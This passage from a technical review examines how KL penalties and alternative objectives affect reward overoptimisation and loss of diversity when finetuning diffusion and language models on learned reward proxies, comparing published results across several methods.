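A comparison of solvers suggests that diversity at a given λ depends on the solver and the training time as well as on the penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues applied two other algorithms to the same control problem at λ = 12,500. The discrete adjoint method differentiates through the simulation, as ELEGANT does, and the continuous adjoint method uses the full adjoint equation. Their final HPSv2 scores were 19.7 and 21.3, and their diversity scores were 53.4 and 48.4, respectively. All three algorithms had the same objective and optimum but produced different results, so at most one can have come close to that optimum. The two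 adjoint methods kept more diversity but improved preference scores much less, probably because training had changed their models less.

The experiments also modify the exact objective in ways that are reasonable engineering choices but weaken the penalty. The memoryless schedule allows almost no change in the last sampling steps, where σ approaches zero. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that a slightly larger σ there made finetuning much faster. At the last of their 40 steps, this adjustment nearly doubles σ², which nearly halves the penalty on a given change in velocity. They also clip large terms in the loss, which removes most of the training signal from the early steps.

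Results also depend on how the models are sampled. Adjoint Matching's advantage over DRaFT-1 grew with 100 or 200 sampling steps, but with 10 steps it disappeared on every measure except diversity. The pretrained model scored 16.2 on HPSv2 with sampling noise and 17.9 without, though in continuous time the two samplers have the same output distribution. HPSv2 differences of a point or two between papers could therefore come from the sampler.

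### Why a second reward model is weaker evidence than ground truth

An unseen reward model has errors of its own. Write its score as s(x) = r*(x) + e′(x), where e′ is its error. The change in its average after finetuning is then

change in E[s] = change in E[r*] + change in E[e′]

If e′ is unrelated to the errors of the proxy, exploiting the proxy gives no systematic gain in e′, and a rise in s is good evidence of a rise in r*. But ImageReward and HPSv2 both learned from people's choices between generated images. If people in both datasets tended to prefer saturated colours, for example, both models might give high scores to images far more saturated than people like. Finetuning on one would then raise the other's score without raising the ground-truth reward.

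A large fall in an independent score is a strong sign that something has gone wrong. A rise is less informative, because it could come from errors that the score shares with the reward used for finetuning. HPSv2 also scores one image at a time, so it can't detect a loss of diversity. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score as high as Adjoint Matching did, although its images for each prompt had become much more alike.

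TFBind's ground truth comes from measurements, which finetuning cannot influence. But its sequences are very short, so the results may not carry over to images, where a pretrained model covers a minute fraction of possible pixel arrays.

### SQDF on aesthetic scores

Kang and colleagues tested SQDF with the same base model and aesthetic predictor as Uehara and colleagues, using 45 animal prompts and three random seeds. With α = 2, the aesthetic score rose from 5.46 to 7.87. ImageReward, which training did not use, rose from 0.93 to 1.14, while HPSv2 stayed at 0.28 (28 on the scale used above). DreamSim diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.58, and LPIPS diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.56.

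In a repeat of the experiment with SDXL, a generator about three times the size, SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.86 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.57, compared with 7.18 and 0.48 for DRaFT-1. SQDF was better on both measures, so stopping at different points on the same trade-off curve cannot explain the result.

Kang and colleagues use the independent scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, to detect semantic collapse. Both take the prompt into account, so they can show that a picture of a bee still resembles a bee. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and serves as a proxy for people's opinions of how attractive a picture is. The independent scores cannot establish whether it was exploited, because they do not show that people find the picture as attractive as an aesthetic score of 7.87 implies.

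Collapse within a prompt would also barely change the diversity figures. Kang and colleagues generate 32 images for each of 45 prompts and average the distances over all pairs of images, but only about 2 per cent of the pairs share a prompt. The fall from 0.75 to 0.58 therefore mainly reflects pictures of different animals becoming more alike, perhaps through shared backgrounds and textures. For variety within a prompt, the paper offers sample images, in which SQDF's outputs look more varied than those of the other methods.

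One experiment tested the penalty by varying its weight in SQDF and in penalised versions of DRaFT and DDPO. SQDF had the best combination of reward, prompt alignment and diversity at most points on the resulting curves. This comparison is fairer than one between SQDF and methods with no penalty. However, the ranges of weights were narrow: 2 to 4 for SQDF, 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT + KL and 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO + KL. The DRaFT + KL curve in particular covers a small part of the results that method could produce.

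The penalty weights are not comparable across methods. SQDF discounts the reward at early steps but applies the KL penalty in full. With a discount factor of 0.9 and fifty steps, the reward at the first step is multiplied by 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so the nominal weight of 2 acts like a weight of about 350 at that step. SQDF's good results are evidence for this combination of penalty and discount. In an experiment without the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly despite the penalty.

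### A proxy that is refitted during finetuning

Kang and colleagues also ran a test in which the proxy is separate from the reward it approximates. They treated the LAION aesthetic predictor as a scarce source of ground-truth scores, limited to 15,360 queries. In each of four rounds, they generated images with the finetuned model, scored them with the predictor, trained a new proxy on the scores, and continued finetuning on that proxy. This is the repeated labelling described in the previous section, with a neural network in place of human raters.

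The comparison includes SEIKO, an earlier method for this setting that backpropagates the proxy's gradient and adds a KL penalty. Both SQDF and SEIKO add an uncertainty bonus to the proxy to encourage exploration. The figures below use the version that estimates uncertainty from several networks. PPO + KL trains directly on the oracle's scores.

| Method | Weight α | Oracle score | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
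|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO + KL | 0.2 | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 0.01 | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 1 | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO's images scored well on the oracle, so errors in its proxy did not prevent gains on the quantity the proxy was meant to approximate. But their ImageReward score fell to −1.69, compared with about 0.9 for the pretrained model in the earlier test. The oracle is itself a learned predictor with errors, and relabelling trained the proxy to reproduce them. Fresh labels from a neural network can only correct the proxy towards that network.

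SQDF reached a slightly higher oracle score without this loss of alignment. Kang and colleagues conclude that SQDF is better even under an identical framework of KL regularisation, but SEIKO's nominal weight was a hundred times smaller. Running SEIKO with a larger weight would help to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the penalty's strength. Kang and colleagues also do not report the proxy scores, so the results do not show how far the proxy overestimated the oracle.

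### DAV on images and DNA enhancers

Lee and colleagues finetuned the same image generator on the same aesthetic score, with 40 animal prompts and three seeds.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

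The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last version saved before overoptimisation. DAV still had a higher aesthetic score and more diversity than either. ImageReward varied widely between runs of the two baselines, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT, so some runs were probably much closer to collapse than others.

Comparing DAV with DAV-KL isolates the effect of the penalty against the original pretrained model. After 100 epochs, DAV-KL's aesthetic score was 1.05 lower than DAV's, while its diversity was 0.05 higher and its ImageReward 0.18 higher. This is the expected trade-off, but an earlier DAV checkpoint with DAV-KL's aesthetic score of 6.99 might have had similar diversity.

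DAS leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and searches among candidate samples during generation, so each sample takes more compute. It had a higher aesthetic score than DAV-KL and kept all of the pretrained model's measured diversity. Search may therefore be a better choice than penalised finetuning for a user who needs only a few images. DAV's main advantage over DAS is that it reaches a higher score, 8.04, without extra compute during sampling.

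Lee and colleagues designed enhancers, DNA sequences that increase the activity of a gene. They used a dataset of 700,000 sequences, each 200 letters long, with enhancer activity measured in human cells. They split it in two and trained a separate network on each part. One network supplied the reward for finetuning, and the other served only as an evaluator. To check biological plausibility, they used a third network that classified whether DNA would be accessible in the cell.

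Over six seeds, DAV gave the best trade-off between predicted activity and Levenshtein diversity among the finetuning methods. It also did well on plausibility and on similarity to the most active natural enhancers. Splitting the data guards against errors specific to the labels in one half, but it would not reveal mistakes that both networks make because they share an architecture and learned from the same kind of assay. The accessibility classifier is more independent, but it measures a different property. As with GFP, the activity of the new sequences is only predicted, and laboratory tests would be needed to confirm it.

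### Penalties and early stopping

Two of these image studies indicate roughly how far unpenalised training can go before it collapses. Uehara and colleagues put the point at an aesthetic score of about 7, and the last usable DRaFT models in Lee and colleagues' study averaged 7.22. ELEGANT, SQDF and DAV all produced recognisable images at scores near or above 8. Stopping the unpenalised methods before they collapsed would not have produced scores this high.

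Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared a penalty with early stopping more directly. They traced one curve by varying λ in Adjoint Matching and another by stopping DRaFT-1 after different numbers of updates. Adjoint Matching had the better trade-offs between diversity, prompt alignment and HPSv2. This is some evidence that a penalty does more than early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models had suggested.

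Yet in each comparison, the methods differ in algorithm as well as penalty. DRaFT-1 trains only through the final sampling step, while Adjoint Matching trains across the whole sampling process. DAV reached its score with no penalty against the original model. The ELEGANT comparison is the closest to controlled because its unpenalised version uses the same solver. However, that version also omits the learned initial distribution, and Uehara and colleagues judged collapse by eye.

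The theory also predicts that ground-truth reward rises to a peak and then falls as the weight shrinks. This could be tested on TFBind, but the published ground-truth means cover only two settings, α = 0.01 and no penalty. Finetuning models at perhaps ten weights and measuring each one's binding activity and diversity would show whether the peak exists and how sharply reward falls on either side.

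The table below gives the main results. Scales differ between tests, so only rows from the same test are comparable. A dash means the results don't include that figure.

| Test | Method | Weight | Proxy reward | Independent reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBind | No KL | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 (ground truth) | 0.0 |
| TFBind | PPO + KL | α = 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.84 (ground truth) | 2.2 (at α = 0.005) |
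| TFBind | ELEGANT | α = 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.88 (ground truth) | 2.5 (at α = 0.005) |
| GFP | ELEGANT | α = 0.1 | 0.98 | – | 2.2 |
| Aesthetic, Uehara | No KL | 0 | 8.80 | – | – |
| Aesthetic, Uehara | ELEGANT | α = 1 | 8.62 | – | – |
| ImageReward | DRaFT-1 | 0 | – | 24.4 (HPSv2) | 27.4 |
| ImageReward | Adjoint Matching | λ = 1,000 | – | 23.3 (HPSv2) | 43.1 |
| ImageReward | Adjoint Matching | λ = 2,500 | – | 24.1 (HPSv2) | 39.9 |
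| ImageReward | Adjoint Matching | λ = 12,500 | – | 24.5 (HPSv2) | 37.2 |
| Aesthetic, Kang | SQDF | α = 2 | 7.87 | 1.14 (ImageReward) | 0.58 (DreamSim) |
| Aesthetic, Lee | DAV | no anchor | 8.04 | 0.95 (ImageReward) | 0.53 (LPIPS) |
| Aesthetic, Lee | DAV-KL | λ > 0 | 6.99 | 1.13 (ImageReward) | 0.58 (LPIPS) |

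## Why the regularised optimum can itself lack diversity, and what has been proposed

A finetuned model may repeat itself because it trained badly or for too long, or because it reached the optimum and the optimum is itself repetitive. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives the second explanation for language and molecule models. The argument uses only the formula for the tilted distribution, so it also applies to diffusion and flow models.

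### Probability ratios at the optimum

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two outputs x and y cancels the constant Z:

p(x)/p(y) = [p_data(x)/p_data(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/α)

Suppose the pretrained model produces x and y equally often, and x scores 0.1 higher. At α = 0.01, the optimum produces x about 22,000 times as often as y. At α = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used weight, the factor is about 10⁴³.

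A proxy reward is rarely accurate enough to justify such factors. If its errors on different outputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05, two outputs with the same ground-truth reward will typically differ by about 0.07 in proxy reward. At α = 0.01, this difference alone makes one of them about 1,200 times as common as the other.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponent is zero and they keep their pretrained ratio at every α. This is common in language-model training, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. If the pretrained model produces one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum, however low α is.

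If a rarer output has a higher reward than a more common one, the two are equally probable at one particular regularisation weight, α. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one group of outputs a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group a reward of 1. The pretrained log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so outputs from the two groups should be equally probable at α = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. After training, the more common outputs were still more probable at α = 0.15, but the rarer ones were more probable at α = 0.10.

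*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every output a positive probability if the pretrained model does. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse in practice, because an output with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled.

### What the penalty preserves

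GX-Chen and colleagues set a demanding standard by calling a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves whatever variety the pretrained model had among its good outputs, so any imbalance among them comes from pretraining. In Dymetman's example with three correct answers, the effective number of outputs approaches 2.9 as α approaches zero.

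When rewards are unequal, a larger α limits the concentration. Suppose the pretrained model produces each of the three images from the first section, with rewards of 9.0, 8.9 and 8.9, 1 per cent of the time, and that the other 97 per cent of its samples have a reward of 5. The table gives the optimum at four values of α.

| α | Mediocre images | Best image | Each of the other two | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
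| 1 | 39% | 22% | 20% | 7.41 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 37% | 31% | 8.89 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 58% | 21% | 8.96 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99.99% | under 0.01% | 9.00 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the reward by 0.11 units but loses two of the three good images. Setting α to 0.5 works well because the reward gap between good and mediocre images is forty times the gap among the good ones. A proxy that grades images continuously has no such gap, so an α large enough to keep the good images varied also keeps more of the mediocre ones. In the Adjoint Matching results, the strongest penalty similarly gave more diversity and a lower preference score.

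### Forward KL as the penalty

Textbooks illustrate the difference between the two directions of KL divergence by fitting a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks. Minimising KL(Gaussian||target) concentrates the Gaussian on one peak, while minimising the forward KL, KL(target||Gaussian), spreads it over both. This suggests replacing the usual penalty with the forward KL, KL(p_data||p).

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the suggestion rests on a confusion. The textbook contrast is about a restricted model and a fixed target. In finetuning, the penalty is part of what defines the target, and changing its direction gives a different one:

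p(x) = α p_data(x)/(Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is the number, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula assumes that the pretrained model sometimes produces an output with the highest reward. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their pretrained probability ratio. When rewards differ, the ratios are less extreme than under the usual penalty, but the best output's probability still approaches 1 as α shrinks towards 0. If the three good images were the only possible outputs and equally common under the pretrained model, the best one would have a probability of 94 per cent at α = 0.01, compared with 99.99 per cent under the usual penalty.

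They also prove that following the gradient of this objective does not minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. To minimise the forward KL to the tilted distribution, one would train on samples from it by ordinary maximum likelihood, but a developer does not have those samples before finetuning. Methods that search for high-reward samples and then train on them, such as DAV, can approximate this.

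The forward KL divergence can also allow reward exploitation, because it penalises removing outputs that the pretrained model produces but does not directly penalise adding outputs that the model never produces. In the straight-line example from the first section, the pretrained samples lie between 0 and 1. Moving half of them to x = 3 gives a forward KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the usual KL divergence is infinite. The move raises the mean proxy reward by 1.25 but lowers the mean ground-truth reward from 0.67 to −1.17.

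### When training misses a diverse target

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, the model learned to give only one of the two answers in all but one of the ordinary runs. This was usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to give.

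Training must have added its own bias, because the lopsided optimum cannot explain all the collapsed runs. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can never favour 2. But if most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the others settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a bias. They consider a model that stores one adjustable number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Under gradient ascent on the average reward alone,

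d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of output i minus the current average. Two equally good outputs have the same a, so the more common one gains faster as long as the average is below their reward. For example, suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 30 and 20 per cent and a wrong one at 50 per cent. Solving the equations numerically, the split between the correct answers goes from 60:40 to about 83:17 by the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time.

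Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when the objective is average reward. Their equation omits the KL penalty, which would pull the ratio back towards its pretrained value. It therefore describes how training can become lopsided on the way to the optimum, but does not show that the regularised optimum is lopsided.

That pull weakens as an output becomes rare, which is when it matters most. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that training estimates the penalty's gradient from the current model's samples, so once a kind of image stops appearing, the batch contains no sign that it is missing. In the same softmax model, suppose two outputs are equally good and were equally common before finetuning. The pull towards an even split is then about 29 times weaker at 99.9:0.1 than at 90:10. At 99.9:0.1, a batch of 24 samples has a 98 per cent chance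 of containing only the common output, in which case a method that compares samples within a group gets no information about the other one.

A model may also be unable to represent the diverse target. As in the earlier comparison of two imperfect models, a small α can then favour repetitive answers over varied ones that are correct slightly less often. For example, a network that makes more mistakes with an unusual method than with the usual one can raise its average reward by dropping the unusual method. Dymetman connects this to a pattern in language models trained with a correctness checker, where the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises but the chance of solving it in many attempts falls, sometimes below that of the original model.

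Another possible target is the pretrained model conditioned on being correct, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as α goes to zero. Dymetman shows that the usual reverse KL cannot measure distance to this target, because it is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer nonzero probability, as every standard language model does. Forward KL is finite and penalises a model for leaving out correct answers. Minimising it amounts to training on correct answers sampled from the pretrained model, which requires many samples when correct answers are rare.

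### Changing the reward to flatten the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), raises the reward of good but rare outputs by just enough to cancel their rarity. The developer chooses a threshold τ and an anchor z, the output with the highest pretrained probability among those that score at least τ. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. For the others, the new reward is

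r̄(x) = r(z) + α (log p_data(z) − log p_data(x))

Substituting this into the tilted distribution cancels p_data(x), so every output above the threshold gets the same probability as the anchor. In Dymetman's example, the probability of each of the three correct answers would approach one third. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from the current batch, and implementing it adds two lines of code.

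On the task with the integers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both answers nearly equally often while still learning the format. A harder test used Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions, with one reward model for training and another for evaluation. GRPO and RLOO are standard policy-gradient methods for language models.

| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward | Phrase diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
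|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the held-out reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds of answer, so only the forward-KL version clearly beats RLOO on these two measures. Diversity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 under all four methods.

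GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for drug design. On one task, the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. The number of structurally distinct clusters among them fell from 67 to 59, a difference within the variation between runs.

MARA would be harder to apply to images, because it needs the pretrained model's probability for each finished sample, which diffusion models do not readily provide. Its target is also questionable for images, because it gives equal density to all high-scoring pixel arrays. These include every adversarial image that the proxy overrates, and such images may greatly outnumber real pictures.

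Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the model's current probability of producing that output. This cancels the advantage that common outputs have during training. With non-negative rewards, the probabilities stop changing when each is proportional to its reward, so an output with a reward of 9.0 is only about 1 per cent more likely than one with a reward of 8.9. The pretrained model no longer affects the target unless the developer adds a KL penalty, which Sinha and colleagues allow.

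Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on a grid with several equally good regions, where the correct distribution is known. GRPO with an entropy bonus collapsed onto one region. Inverse probability scaling found all of them in two dimensions and cut the distance from the correct distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report less collapse on language and molecule tasks, with equal or better performance.

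Sampling outputs in proportion to their reward works well only if bad outputs score close to zero. If three images scored about 9 and 97 mediocre ones scored 5, the good images would make up only 5 per cent of samples. The algorithm also estimates each output's probability by counting repeats within a group. Images almost never repeat exactly, so every count would be one. All the rewards would then grow by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation would cancel. To avoid this, images would first need to be sorted into categories.

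Another family of proposals replaces the KL penalty with a different f-divergence. An f-divergence of p from p_data is the average of f(p/p_data) over samples from p_data, for a convex function f. Both directions of KL and the chi-squared divergence belong to the family. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that research on language models has neglected these alternatives as a remedy for diversity collapse. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the optimum for any smooth f-divergence penalty:

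f′(p(x)/p_data(x)) = (r(x) − c)/α

wherever p(x) is positive, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the usual KL, solving this gives the exponential tilt. For chi-squared, the ratio p/p_data grows only in proportion to the reward, which avoids factors like 22,000. But for every strictly convex f the ratio depends on x only through its reward, so equally rewarded outputs still keep their pretrained ratio. Choosing another f-divergence can therefore reduce the dominance of slightly better outputs, but it cannot raise a rare output relative to an equally good common one.

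Tang's method of changing the reward lets diffusion models use such targets. Training on α log g(r(x)) instead of r(x), for any positive function g, makes the optimum proportional to p_data(x) g(r(x)).

### Rewarding differences between samples

A reward that depends on the rest of the batch can raise rare outputs without using their pretrained probabilities. Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT (diversity-incentivized reinforcement fine-tuning), builds on GRPO and makes three changes:

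- For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of close neighbours, which leaves out reward outliers.
- It adds random noise to the numerical encoding of the prompt, mostly in the early sampling steps.
- It gives each image a bonus for its distance from the others in its group, measured with DreamSim.

The bonus changes the optimal model, as it must to make that model more diverse, although Liu and colleagues present a proof that it does not. They write the bonus as a sum of changes in diversity from one sampling step to the next, a form that in standard reinforcement-learning theory does not affect the optimum. But the standard result holds only if the last term of the sum is the same for every trajectory, and here that term is the diversity of the finished image, which varies.

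Researchers finetuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore, a learned model of human preference, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. DiverseGRPO is another recent method for preserving diversity.

| Method | Reward, SD 1.5 | DreamSim diversity, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 3.5 | DreamSim diversity, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
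| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

DRIFT had the highest reward among the finetuned models and lost the least diversity. Its bonus uses DreamSim, but on SD 1.5 it also did better on a separate diversity measure based on CLIP features, scoring 0.143 against 0.110 for GRPO with the KL penalty. When the reward was HPSv2, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score, another diversity measure, than DRIFT (48.7 against 45.9).

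The KL penalty on its own recovered only about a tenth of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had lost in the PickScore runs. A stronger penalty might have recovered more.

Two ablations isolate parts of DRIFT. Adding noise to the prompts during training raised diversity by 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the measure, while adding it only at test time made no noticeable difference. Training on clusters of similar images gave 9 to 31 per cent more diversity than training on groups with widely spread rewards. That comparison probably overstates the benefit over ordinary GRPO, which does not seek out widely spread rewards.

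Passaro and colleagues' method, DFR (distributional functional rewards), applies a penalty to the distribution of finished images. It keeps the velocity anchor for stability and to limit drift. The objective subtracts λ times a convex measure R(p) of the whole distribution, and the derivative of R gives each sample its own bonus or penalty. In the simplest version, the extra reward is

E_{x′ from p}[ρ(x, x′)] − E_{y from p_data}[ρ(x, y)]

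where ρ is a power of the ordinary distance between two images in the model's compressed representation. The first term rewards an image for being far from the finetuned model's other images, and the second penalises it for being far from the pretrained model's. This version corresponds to a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Another uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features, and a third rewards DreamSim diversity alone.

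The DreamSim version can change the optimum substantially. Suppose two outputs are equally common under the pretrained model, have perpendicular feature vectors and differ in reward by 0.1. With the KL penalty alone, the optimum at α = 0.01 favours the higher-reward output by 22,000 to 1. Adding the diversity term with λ = 0.1 reduces this ratio to about 8 to 1, because the bonus for the rarer output grows as the other becomes more common. If the two outputs instead have equal rewards but a pretrained ratio of 9 to 1, the same term reduces the ratio to about 1.4 to 1. An f-divergence penalty would leave the ratio between equally rewarded outputs unchanged.

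Passaro and colleagues compared DFR with RAM, the method it extends, on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They first varied the weight of RAM's velocity anchor, then compared models at the first checkpoint to reach a given score. The table gives the results at a GenEval score of 0.96. GenEval tests whether an image combines objects as the prompt asks. Both measures in the table use 64 images per prompt. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images, and lower is better.

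| Method | Drift | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, the only anchor weight to reach 0.96 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| DFR with MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The version whose reward uses DreamSim gained the most diversity, 29 per cent. However, its training and evaluation used different but closely related branches of the DreamSim network, so the MMD version's 13 per cent gain, achieved without image-recognition features, is more convincing evidence of a general improvement. On a second task, drawing legible text, the MMD version was barely more diverse than the best RAM model (0.197 against 0.192), though it drifted less.

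These results suggest that tuning the anchor alone has limits. Raising its weight from 1 to 3 increased RAM's diversity from 0.163 to 0.184 at a GenEval score of 0.95, but at a weight of 4 the model no longer reached that score. DFR made each training step take 3 to 9 per cent longer and did not restore the pretrained model's diversity of 0.302.

### Changing which steps training updates

The *iADD* method changes the training procedure but not the reward. It first updates only a few sampling steps, chosen for their strong effect on the final image, and later includes more. It also splits each partly finished sample into four, drops the less promising copies and duplicates the others.

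*iADD*'s comparison of training with and without a KL penalty, mentioned earlier, used 45 prompts such as "a dog riding a bike". The reward was CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.358 | 1.286 | 28% |
| *iADD* with KL penalty | 0.380 | 1.300 | 56% |
| *iADD* without KL penalty | 0.383 | 1.304 | 78% |

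The Inception Score combines image quality and diversity. In the first two columns, the differences between *iADD* with and without the penalty are tiny, and the two rows come from different evaluation procedures. The large difference is on the hard prompts, for which the pretrained model seldom produces a good image. A KL penalty probably limits improvement most on these prompts, because success on them requires making rare outputs more likely.

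CLIP scores also determine what counts as success, but they can be wrong. The paper gives the example of "chicken playing chess", for which CLIP may give a high score to cooked chicken beside a chessboard. However, 40 human raters in a blind test chose *iADD*'s images more often than DDPO's, so the gains are not all due to reward exploitation.

### Rare outputs and errors in the proxy

The usual KL penalty limits exploitation because it penalises rare outputs, where the proxy reward has had the least data and is more likely to be wrong. Any method that weakens this penalty on rare outputs could let the model exploit those errors again. None of these studies varies the penalty on rare outputs while tracking a ground-truth reward, so what follows is inferred from the formulas.

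The four-output example from the second section illustrates the risk. Outputs B and C are good, while D is very rare and its proxy reward is too high. In the table, each weight is chosen so that the mean proxy reward is 1.05, the value for the usual penalty at α = 0.5. The exception is inverse probability scaling, which has no weight to set and has a mean proxy reward of 2.2.

| Method | Share of D | Ratio of B to C | Mean ground-truth reward |
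|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 10% | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Forward KL | 22% | 3 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Chi-squared | 2.5% | 3 to 1 | 0.97 |
| MARA, threshold at 1 | 21% | 1 to 1 | 0.42 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL | 60% | 1 to 1 | 0.40 |

The two methods that even out the good outputs also give D a much larger share. Chi-squared does best because it most heavily penalises multiplying a small probability by a large factor, but it leaves B three times as common as C.

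MARA has an advantage that the table does not show. It ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so D gains nothing extra from its inflated score. At α = 0.25, MARA gives D 33 per cent of the probability, while the usual objective gives it 88 per cent. This protection weakens as the number of overrated outputs grows. If a hundred different outputs with the same total pretrained probability replaced D, MARA's target at α = 0.5 would give them a combined 98 per cent, while the usual objective would still give them 10 per cent.

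A diversity bonus can also either raise or lower the share of an overrated output. Adding the DreamSim version of DFR to the four-output example, with λ = 1 and perpendicular features, raises D's share from 10 to 14 per cent at α = 0.5 but lowers it from 88 to 60 per cent at α = 0.25. The bonus favours outputs that the current model rarely produces, so it helps an overrated output while that output is rare and hinders it once the model has collapsed onto it.

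The available measurements are more encouraging, though indirect. The held-out reward rose under MARA, and Passaro and colleagues found that DFR's scores on two other preference models were comparable to RAM's. However, Liu and colleagues capped DRIFT's diversity bonus to guard against this danger, because noisy or low-quality images can be far from everything else in the batch. A laboratory test of rare molecules chosen by one of these methods would be much stronger evidence than another learned score.
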